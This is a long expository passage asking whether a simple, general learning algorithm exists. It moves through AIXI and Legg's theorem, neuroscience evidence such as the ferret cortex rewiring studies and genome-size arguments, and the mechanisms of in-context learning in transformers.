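a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_{q : q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior, with each program q as a possible environment that takes in actions and returns percepts. A program contributes only if it reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far. The bracket is the total reward from now until the final step m. The sums over percepts average over what the environment might do, and each max represents the agent choosing its best action at a later step. The arg max at the front selects the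 action to take now.

Exploration follows from AIXI's formula without a separate instruction for it. For example, AIXI might have two buttons to choose from and two remaining programs with weights in the ratio 32 to 1. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives 0 under the more likely program and 20 under the other. If one press remains, the expected reward is 1 for the left button and 20/33, or about 0.61, for the right, so AIXI presses left. If two presses remain, pressing left twice gives 2. Pressing right first has a 1 in 33 chance of giving 40 in total, and otherwise AIXI switches to the left button and gets 1. That averages 72/33, or about 2.18, so AIXI tries the right button first.

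AIXI's guarantee is weaker than the one for prediction. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. An agent that hasn't been told which environment it is in can lose all later reward with its first action. Hutter expects AIXI to be the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he proves a more modest property, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

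In 2007 Hutter and his student Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. An agent π scores

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all computable environments that pay rewards, and V is the agent's expected total reward in each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the average over tasks that Dhar and colleagues use, with the difference that simplicity now fixes the probability of each task. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agents share the same universal machine and weighting. But any single environment as complicated as driving through a city has so little weight that failing in it barely changes an agent's score. The measure is general in a sense that may have little to do with the range of work people do.

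### What it would cost to run

Calculating M(x) requires finding every program whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish these from programs that never print anything. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate the prior better and better. Running more programs for longer adds to the sum, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. The same obstacle makes K, and therefore the Legg–Hutter score, incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is also incomputable, whichever universal machine it uses. If it were computable, an environment could run a copy of it, anticipate its predictions and contradict them.

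AIXI is therefore a definition rather than an algorithm. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to some length, and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

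AIXItl is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. By this standard of provable claims, it also does at least as well as any program within those limits whose claims have a short enough proof. So if a program of ordinary size and speed can do people's intellectual work and justify its choices in this way, a simple algorithm that can match it was published over two decades ago.

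AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps per action, after a setup that takes even longer. With l = 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. The roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 would be enough to run every program of up to 77 bits (less than ten characters) for one step each. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) removes the limit on program length, but searching more programs does not make the method practical.

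A short general algorithm exists if speed doesn't matter, so the dispute is about whether a short and fast one exists. The theory doesn't prove that one does. Hutter disagreed with researchers who think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but he conceded that a practical system should probably start with many special-purpose methods. He also suggested that evolution might have stored the results of an enormous computation in our genes. If so, an efficient algorithm might not follow from any simple definition.

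### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method is simple and powerful but incomputable, so it is natural to look for a computable method that is almost as simple and almost as powerful. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that there is a limit to this. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allows it unlimited data and computing time. Let C_n be the set of all computable sequences with complexity at most n. The theorem is that any computable predictor p that can learn every sequence in C_n must satisfy

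K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. For example, if p guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 101010…. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a few instructions for flipping its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p learns everything in C_n, this sequence must lie outside C_n. Its complexity is therefore more than n, and p can't be much simpler than that. The argument also holds if p gives probabilities, because the generator can choose the bit to which p assigns the lower probability.

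Legg also constructs a predictor that learns all of C_n and is only slightly more complex than n. It is a short search program with one number built in, the count of programs of up to n bits that keep printing forever. The search program runs all those programs until that many have printed enough bits, and then predicts from one that matches the data. The complexity that the theorem demands therefore comes mostly from this number, not from a library of special methods. The number is about n bits long, and no general procedure can calculate it.

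He also finds that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor learns everything in C_n. If they could, a short program could search through proofs and print such a predictor, which would then have a short description after all. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The history of language models fits that conclusion but hardly tests it, since engineers experiment for many other reasons.

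The theorem rules out less in the dispute about general intelligence than its title suggests. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point onward, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. At bit n, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits. Sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to compute, and there is little reason to think that language, weather or physics consists of such sequences. But this predictor is useless in practice, because it needs around 10^60 steps by the hundredth bit.

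A fast and simple predictor fails on less exotic sequences. A program can generate a sequence that defeats the predictor by running a copy of it and outputting the opposite of each prediction, which takes barely longer than running the predictor itself. Such a sequence exists for every practical learner, including GPT-4 and, if a computer can simulate a brain, every person. But a planet's orbit doesn't contain a copy of the learner, so the problem arises mostly with opponents. Someone with a copy of your program could hide a coin in one hand and make you guess wrong every time. People have general intelligence despite this vulnerability, so the theorem is weak evidence against a simple algorithm for general intelligence.

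### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if every possible assignment of answers to questions is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on questions they have not seen. This better-known result appears to rule out general learning. In the addition table, for example, suppose that each of the 5,000 unseen pairs were equally likely to have any answer from 0 to 198, independently of the others. The 5,000 known sums would then contain no information about the rest, and the program that carries, the interpolator and a table that always guesses 99 would each get about 25 right.

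The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world in which almost all data are noise. Fewer than 2^900 programs are shorter than 900 bits, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one string in 10^30 can be compressed by more than 100 bits. Text, photographs and sums compress far better than that, so real data are a tiny fraction of possible data. A learner that assumes structure will do better on real data and worse on patternless data, which nobody needs to predict.

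The theorem still implies that a learner must assume something. This doesn't count against a simple algorithm as long as the useful assumption is short, and "prefer short programs" is very short. We don't know whether such a broad preference is enough to learn quickly, or whether a fast learner needs many specific assumptions, such as ones about objects, space and other people. Neural networks seem to have a similarly broad preference, though nobody programmed it in. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) links this preference to Solomonoff's prior. If that is right, ordinary training already includes a rough version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

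### Networks trained on random programs

A more direct approach is to train a network to imitate Solomonoff induction, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time, using the same cross-entropy loss as GPT-3. Random programs produce strings with the frequencies that Solomonoff's prior assigns, up to limits on length and running time. A network that reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data of this kind would therefore give the prior's predictions. This assumes that the network has enough capacity and that training finds the right weights, which the researchers call unrealistic.

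The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing its contents, looping and printing. Each ran for 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The researchers compared five architectures, including LSTMs and transformers, in three sizes. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

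They also trained networks separately on two other sources. One produces bits whose probabilities depend on a varying number of the preceding bits, and its best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor, and the largest LSTM came close. The other source mixes 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and the largest transformer clearly did best on it. Larger networks generally did better on all the sources. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that infers the hidden rule of a new sequence without changing its weights, at least for the kinds of rule it has trained on.

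The evidence for anything universal is weaker. No one can calculate Solomonoff's own loss on the random programs' outputs, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on it. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the researchers describe it as loose. Training transformers on random programs slightly increased their accuracy on the 15 tasks. The increase may have been small partly because only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything irregular. The researchers later found a way of sampling that produced interesting outputs 137 times as often, but had not yet retrained the networks on those outputs.

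The most telling test used sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. Soon after symbol 256, the transformers got much worse, often ten times worse than the other architectures, while the LSTMs held up best. Solomonoff's method would have kept improving, since more data can only eliminate more wrong programs. The transformers may have failed partly because they marked each position with a fixed pattern of numbers, and the patterns for positions past 256 had never appeared in training. Even so, this is the same type of failure as an addition program that works up to 99, and it occurred in the architecture that did best within the training range.

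Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn new tasks from a prompt could be a sign of approximate Solomonoff induction. They point out that human text has an advantage over random programs because it is full of patterns people care about. But calling a model an approximation of Solomonoff induction leaves open where the approximation holds.

### Learning as time saved

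If unlimited search can solve anything, then accuracy alone can't show that a system has learned. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop this point for tasks where a program can check a proposed answer, such as proofs or code with tests. They start from a method that Leonid Levin and Solomonoff devised, which runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a specialised solver A takes time T_A on a problem, the universal solver needs at most about

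T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A

This does not violate the no-free-lunch theorem, because the search time includes the factor 2^ℓ(A). If A is 40 bits long and takes one second to run, the search could take about 35,000 years.

Experience can reduce that factor. A system that has already met most of the parts of A may be able to describe it in 10 bits, and then the search takes about 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this:

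log₂(greatest possible speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. In the example, I(h : D) is 30 bits, so the speed-up is 2^30, or about a billion.

They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data. Data from a very simple process can save a universal solver very little time, and data drawn from Solomonoff's prior would save it none. This is compatible with the DeepMind experiment, in which networks did learn from such data, because the theorem is about a solver that can already search through all programs, while the networks started with random weights and had to acquire whatever ability they had. When the search is built in, the speed-up has to come from the detail of the world. On this account, a short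 learning algorithm would need enormous training data, so a model's need for a lot of text is not in itself a sign that its algorithm is wrong.

Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more computing power could become what they call savants, which find correct answers by brute force and gain no insight that would carry over to other problems. They therefore want to measure success per unit of time or computation. A system that solves a problem on its first attempt can get the same benchmark score as one that needs a thousand equally long attempts and a checker, although the second system did about ten bits' worth of extra searching.

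This usefully corrects how most benchmarks report results, but the theorems cover only tasks with a reliable checker, and much intellectual work has none. A lookup table is also fast, so a test of time saved still needs problems whose solutions were not in the training data.

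## The human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists

Solomonoff's method is short and general but far too slow to run. The human brain learns a very wide range of things at a practical speed, on about 20 watts, so some fast general way of learning must exist. It is less clear that the brain's way of learning is simple, because that depends on how much of its ability is built in.

### Byrnes's argument

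Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles most of perception, language and planning. He describes the whole cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and runs on tissue that repeats the same small unit about 100 million times. He thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence.

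He also gives an argument for people who reject this picture of the cortex. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change that design after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets. Life on the African savannah can't have selected for rocket engineering, so the brain must be able to learn things it didn't evolve to do.

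These premises suggest that a fairly simple algorithm exists. Byrnes argues from the state of neuroscience that it is still undiscovered. There are dozens of theories of what each of the cortex's six or so layers does, and they all conflict. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that learned to see, talk and do research, but existing simulations are toy models.

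The rocket is a better example than farming. In *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James C. Scott describes hunter-gatherers burning land and encouraging useful wild plants, so farming was a smaller step than it looks. But many people developed the rocket over centuries, building on each other's results. They all had the same kind of brain, so the point about one design still holds, but culture must explain some of what Byrnes attributes to the algorithm.

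A bigger problem with the argument from failed simulations is that even a perfect simulation of a newborn's cortex would do nothing impressive without a body, years of experience and other people to learn from. A correct theory could therefore look like a toy model. Engineers may also have found the algorithm already without recognising that the brain uses it. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that work on machine-learning models has basically uncovered many of the cortex's secrets.

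### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because it receives signals from the eyes. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reports that the main cell types and connection patterns are largely the same across cortical areas and across mammals, and that a single algorithmic motif may underlie them. But it concludes that different cell types do different jobs, so even the repeated circuit may be fairly complicated.

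Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the idea by routing visual input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. The researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, a relay that passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres growing from the eyes then connected to the relay instead. The primary auditory cortex of a ferret rewired this way comes to resemble primary visual cortex in how it responds to visual stimuli (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999, *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*).

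Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles, forming an orderly map. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to ferrets with rewired auditory cortex while recording from that cortex with a camera and electrodes. Its cells were about as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex, and they also formed a map. Two ordinary ferrets showed no such visual activity in their auditory cortex.

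But the map in the rewired cortex was less orderly. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. (A pinwheel is a point around which cells preferring every angle are arranged.) These figures come from only four rewired and three normal animals. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, also found that each cell in the rewired cortex responded to a larger part of the scene than a cell in visual cortex.

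The laboratory then tested whether ferrets could use this kind of vision. It rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go left when the normal side saw a light and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) explains that an animal that took this signal for a sound would have gone right. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with only the rewired pathway, although the stripes had to be coarser than for normal vision.

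This is good evidence that much the same learning procedure works for sight and hearing, but weaker evidence about the rest of the cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, note that after nearly four decades of looking, neuroscientists had not agreed on whether a single repeated circuit exists. In their accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), they suggest that the cortex may instead contain a varied set of computational building blocks. They point out that the ferret experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which might share a pattern-recognition design that the frontal areas lack. They knew of no published experiment that had successfully routed vision to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

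### Braille in the visual cortex

People who have been blind since early life provide similar evidence without surgery. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activated these people's primary visual cortex. A year later, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that blind readers made more mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupted this area, so its activity was contributing to the reading.

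The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined ten influential studies of reorganisation and reject a common explanation, that the brain assigns unused visual cortex to a new function. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), they accept that brains adapt, but argue that the areas involved use capacities they have had since birth and do not acquire unrelated new functions.

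An experiment with sighted people fits their account. Lotfi Merabet and colleagues (2008) blindfolded volunteers for five days while teaching them Braille. By the end, touch activated their visual cortex, but the effect disappeared within a day of removing the blindfolds. New long-range connections are unlikely to have grown and disappeared that quickly, so signals from the fingers could probably reach the visual cortex before the experiment began.

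This weakens the inference from Braille readers to the claim that any piece of cortex can learn anything. But it contradicts Byrnes less than it seems to. If visual cortex is general-purpose tissue with some connections to touch from birth, it should have this kind of latent capacity. Makin and Krakauer mainly dispute that an area changes its function later, while Byrnes's claim is about what it could have learned from the start. Sending visual signals to the prefrontal cortex of newborn animals would be a better test of his claim.

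### Ten computations or one algorithm

Marcus and colleagues made a preliminary table of ten kinds of computation that the cortex may perform, including rapid classification, working memory, decision-making and putting events in order. Another is variable binding, temporarily tying a value to a placeholder, such as a number to the x in an equation or a noun to the subject of a sentence. For some of these computations they listed several possible neural mechanisms, since nobody knew which ones the brain uses.

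Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to show that a single algorithm could do all ten. He later added a warning that the essay contains mistakes. His argument relies on combining compatible generative models, an idea that also underlies his doubts about transformers. For the sentence "You jump", a model of "you" predicts a noun, a model of "jump" predicts a verb, and a third model predicts that a subject noun comes before its verb. He admitted he had not thought about this in depth. The sketch does not explain how the brain distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which contain the same words.

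A better reply is that the 96 layers of GPT-3, a transformer, have nearly the same design and start with random weights, yet the trained model can keep track of who bit whom. A table of what an adult cortex computes describes the equivalent of a trained model, so we can't tell from it how many learning algorithms produced those computations.

Physical differences between areas are better evidence against uniformity. The FAQ reports that one class makes up about 75% of the inhibitory cells in primary visual cortex, while a different class is the most common in prefrontal cortex. The main output cells in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps where most incoming connections attach, as those in primary visual cortex. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in frontal areas get stronger.

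Byrnes compares such differences to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training a network, such as its width. He also accepts that genes specify a rough plan of which areas connect. He guesses that visual cortex wired to the muscles would learn to control movement, but not quite as well as motor cortex does. Treating the number of spines as a setting seems reasonable. Connections that respond to repeated signals in opposite ways are harder to treat as a setting, because that difference might change the algorithm itself. The uniformity hypothesis explains very little if Byrnes can call every difference a setting.

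### Less than a gigabyte

The argument from the genome does not depend on how uniform the cortex is. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

GPT-3's weights take up about 450 times as much space as the human genome, which must contain the instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain.

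The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. Genes therefore can't specify each connection individually. The detail in an adult brain must come largely from experience, chance, or rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly.

But the genome's 0.78 gigabytes is a lot of space for a learning algorithm. It would fill about 1,500 books of half a million characters each, while Karpathy's complete training program for a small GPT is 200 lines. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only roughly 5 to 10% of the genome, or about 40 to 80 megabytes. If 10 megabytes of this described the brain's learning machinery, that would still be comparable to 250,000 lines of computer code. The genome is too small to give a newborn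 an adult's knowledge, but it is easily large enough to specify hundreds of specialised brain parts.

The genome also needs a cell to read it. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a description depends on the machine that runs it, and here that machine is an egg cell, the womb and a good deal of chemistry. For example, proteins fold into shape on their own, so the genome needs no instructions for simulating the folding. This machinery probably doesn't contain much knowledge about how to think, because liver cells use most of it too. But a program that reproduced the brain's algorithm on a computer might have to specify some things that chemistry does automatically.

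Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit on how much changed recently. They differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage. Recording one change takes about 33 bits, 31.5 for its position and 1.6 for the new letter, so 17.5 million changes take around 70 megabytes. Insertions and deletions add to this, but most of the changes probably have no effect on the brain.

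If the changes were small, most of the learning machinery is much older than humans. The ferret experiments and the similarity of the cortex across mammals also suggest this. But ferrets and chimpanzees have not developed advanced technology, so the shared machinery can't be sufficient on its own. The difference might come from brain size, since the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. It might also come from language and culture, or from a small change to the algorithm that had a large effect. If size explains most of the difference, the brain is also an argument for scaling up.

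### Many parts, or mostly content

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought people should stop looking for a core. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick" and that intelligence comes from the great diversity of the mind's parts. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues against a related view, called evolved modularity, in which the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and learning mostly adjusts them.

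The genome has room for Minsky's parts, but his view has more trouble explaining skills such as reading. Reading is only a few thousand years old, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until recently, so evolution can't have built a part specifically for it. Reading may plausibly combine older parts for recognising shapes, hearing speech and ordering events, but something would still have to learn how to combine them, and do the same for skills as different as driving.

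The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Hanson argued that a capable mind depends mostly on having accumulated a lot of good knowledge and methods, and that people overrate architecture. Language models are partial evidence for this, since a GPT is useless until training has set its weights. But his claim is compatible with a simple algorithm for acquiring the knowledge and methods.

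Another objection is that the brain is a strange example of simplicity. It has many cell types, chemical signals and specialized circuits, while a description of attention, feedforward networks and gradient descent fits in a few pages. If Byrnes means that the brain's algorithm is shorter than GPT's, nothing in the evidence supports this.

However, his argument requires only that the brain's algorithm is short enough for people to find and that it learns better than current methods do, not that it is shorter. Some of the brain's complexity may also come from building the algorithm out of cells. For example, Byrnes suggests that slow nerve signals force the brain to synchronise different regions with complicated machinery, which a computer wouldn't need. But nobody can say how much of the brain a computer could do without until somebody understands the algorithm.

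### Learning and innate drives

Byrnes does not think the whole brain is simple. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his introduction to brain-like AGI, he argues that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum learn from scratch. The striatum, under the cortex, helps select actions, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement. He calls most of the rest, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem.

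Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part is not much use at birth, but it gradually develops a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will go. The steering part supplies innate reactions and drives, such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people, which play the role of rewards in reinforcement learning. Evolution could have added hundreds of specialized circuits to the steering part without making the learning algorithm more complicated.

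One of his arguments for learning from scratch is that some brain circuits seem to scramble their input at random so that similar signals become easier to tell apart. Whatever receives the scrambled signals has to learn what they mean, because genes could not encode those meanings in advance. But the moment when learning starts is hard to identify. Connections form, adjust and disappear throughout development, and waves of spontaneous activity from the eyes help shape the visual system before the eyes open. Structure that looks built-in at birth may already be partly learned, and genes continue to affect development long afterwards.

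Some people accept this division of the brain but draw the opposite conclusion about language models. They think the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same job, building a large predictive model of the world, and that language models lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. AGI would then be a language model with some important additions, and there would be little need to search for a better learning algorithm.

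When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils had no shared sign language. Over the following years they created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that a language model trained without any grammatical language would never do this, because it learns by imitating text. But in 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel showed that simulated agents with no language data developed simple signals with consistent meanings when they had to cooperate to reach their goals. The agents used ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent. Their language was tiny compared with the children's, but it suggests that a reason to communicate may matter as much as the learning algorithm.

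Drives can't be the whole explanation either. Some people are born unable to feel pain because of a mutation in a single gene, and they generally have normal intelligence, so people can lack a very powerful drive and still have a general ability to learn. Lacking curiosity or any interest in other people might do much more damage. If a few such drives do matter a great deal, a simple algorithm would still need the right rewards, and the description of those rewards would count toward its length.

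### What a child learns from

The clearest difference between people and language models is how much language they need. By the age of 13, a child has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words, which is 2,100 times as many. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 100,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

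Children also see, touch and move, and Yann LeCun argues that this gives them much more data than language alone. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second coming from the eyes. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than the text used to train a large language model. But most of it is highly repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and grow up with ordinary intelligence, so the visual data can't be essential.

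BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Many of the tests concern grammar. In one kind, a model gets two nearly identical sentences and passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The organisers reported that the first year's winning approach outscored models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 was a single network trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

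These results show that a transformer can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words, but not that it can become generally capable on so little text. Models did much worse on a 2024 test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, scoring not far above chance. Entries that used more computation tended to do better, and some models went over the same text hundreds of times. For the 2025 competition, the organisers limited training to ten passes. Children rehearse and remember what they hear, so it is hard to say how many passes would make a fair comparison with them.

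Evolution's role in a child's learning is more like that of engineers choosing a model's architecture and training method than like pretraining. Billions of animals lived and died before the child was born, but each generation could pass on only its genome, apart from what it taught its young. The part of the genome that selection preserves is perhaps 80 megabytes, while the filtered web text for GPT-3 came to 570 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything like the factual knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining.

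Even so, a few thousand well-chosen inherited bits about objects, space or faces could greatly reduce the experience that a child needs. In Achille and Soatto's account, 30 useful bits can speed up a search by a factor of a billion, and a megabyte contains eight million bits. If such inherited information explains most of the gap, researchers may have to find many separate assumptions, and the result would look less like a simple algorithm. BabyLM slightly weakens this explanation for grammar, since general-purpose networks learned so much of it without any such information.

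### One gaming card

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain would perform between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations by the age of 30, with a middle estimate of 10²⁴.

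If the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, GPT-3's training used about as much computation as a brain does in ten years. GPT-4's training, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would equal more than 600 years, so a lack of computation would not explain why GPT-4 was less capable than a person in many ways. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, however, GPT-4's training equals only about six years of brain activity. The comparison is too uncertain to show by itself that the algorithm explains the gap.

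Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm needs much less computation than these figures suggest. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed and could train it from scratch. He expects training to take 1,000 times less computation than language models took in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that is 2 × 10²² operations. A card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, at up to 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do it in a little over three weeks. He thinks researchers would use something like those ten processors and finish training in a couple of weeks.

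The most concrete objection is about memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses corresponds to one weight, and each weight takes one byte, the model needs 100 terabytes. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, which is about 3,000 times too small. Moving the weights in and out of slower storage would make the model far too slow.

A synapse is probably not equivalent to a weight, though. Brains may need many synapses to store one fact reliably, because individual synapses are noisy and cells die. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult has learned about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A gaming card can hold hundreds of times as much. But his experiments measured what people could recognise or recall, so they would have missed most of what someone knows about how to catch a ball or follow an argument. The real requirement probably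 lies between Landauer's figure and the estimate based on synapse count, which differ by a factor of 800,000.

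## Learning with fixed weights: the linear algebra thought experiment

A person's synapses change throughout life, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A model can still get better at a task from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 did, which researchers call in-context learning. Fixed weights may not matter much if this learning can continue indefinitely, but if it stops after a few steps, GPT-style training doesn't produce the ability to keep learning that every child has.

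### Copying and recognising

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest known mechanism, the induction head. A head is one of the attention comparisons that run in parallel within a layer. First, a head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in the text and the current token is "Mrs", the induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next token.

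This rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training, so it is more than a table of common phrases. It can also mislead models. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" follows two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and models get worse at predicting "Potter" there once they have induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appeared in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. One-layer models never showed this jump, because induction heads need two layers. When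 the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed it too. Removing the induction heads from small models without feedforward networks eliminated almost all the difference, but for large models the researchers had only correlational evidence.

The results are different for tasks with worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave 12 models ten examples of a task followed by a new case. Accuracy depended mainly on what they call function vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the average into a prompt with scrambled answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads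 reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the best function vector heads were kept. Some function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

If one averaged output can replace ten correct examples, the examples probably serve mostly to identify a task the model can already do, which is closer to recognition than to learning. But models can do more than recognise familiar tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test with artificial token sequences that contained no familiar task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

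### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A transformer can also do something closer to training during a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked this out for regression, where the prompt contains N inputs x_i with their outputs y_i and the model has to find a rule of the form y = Wx. Start with W at zero and take one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. The prediction for a new input x is then

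ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

where η is the step size. This is attention with x as the query, the old inputs as keys and their outputs as values, except that it leaves out the exponential that turns scores into shares.

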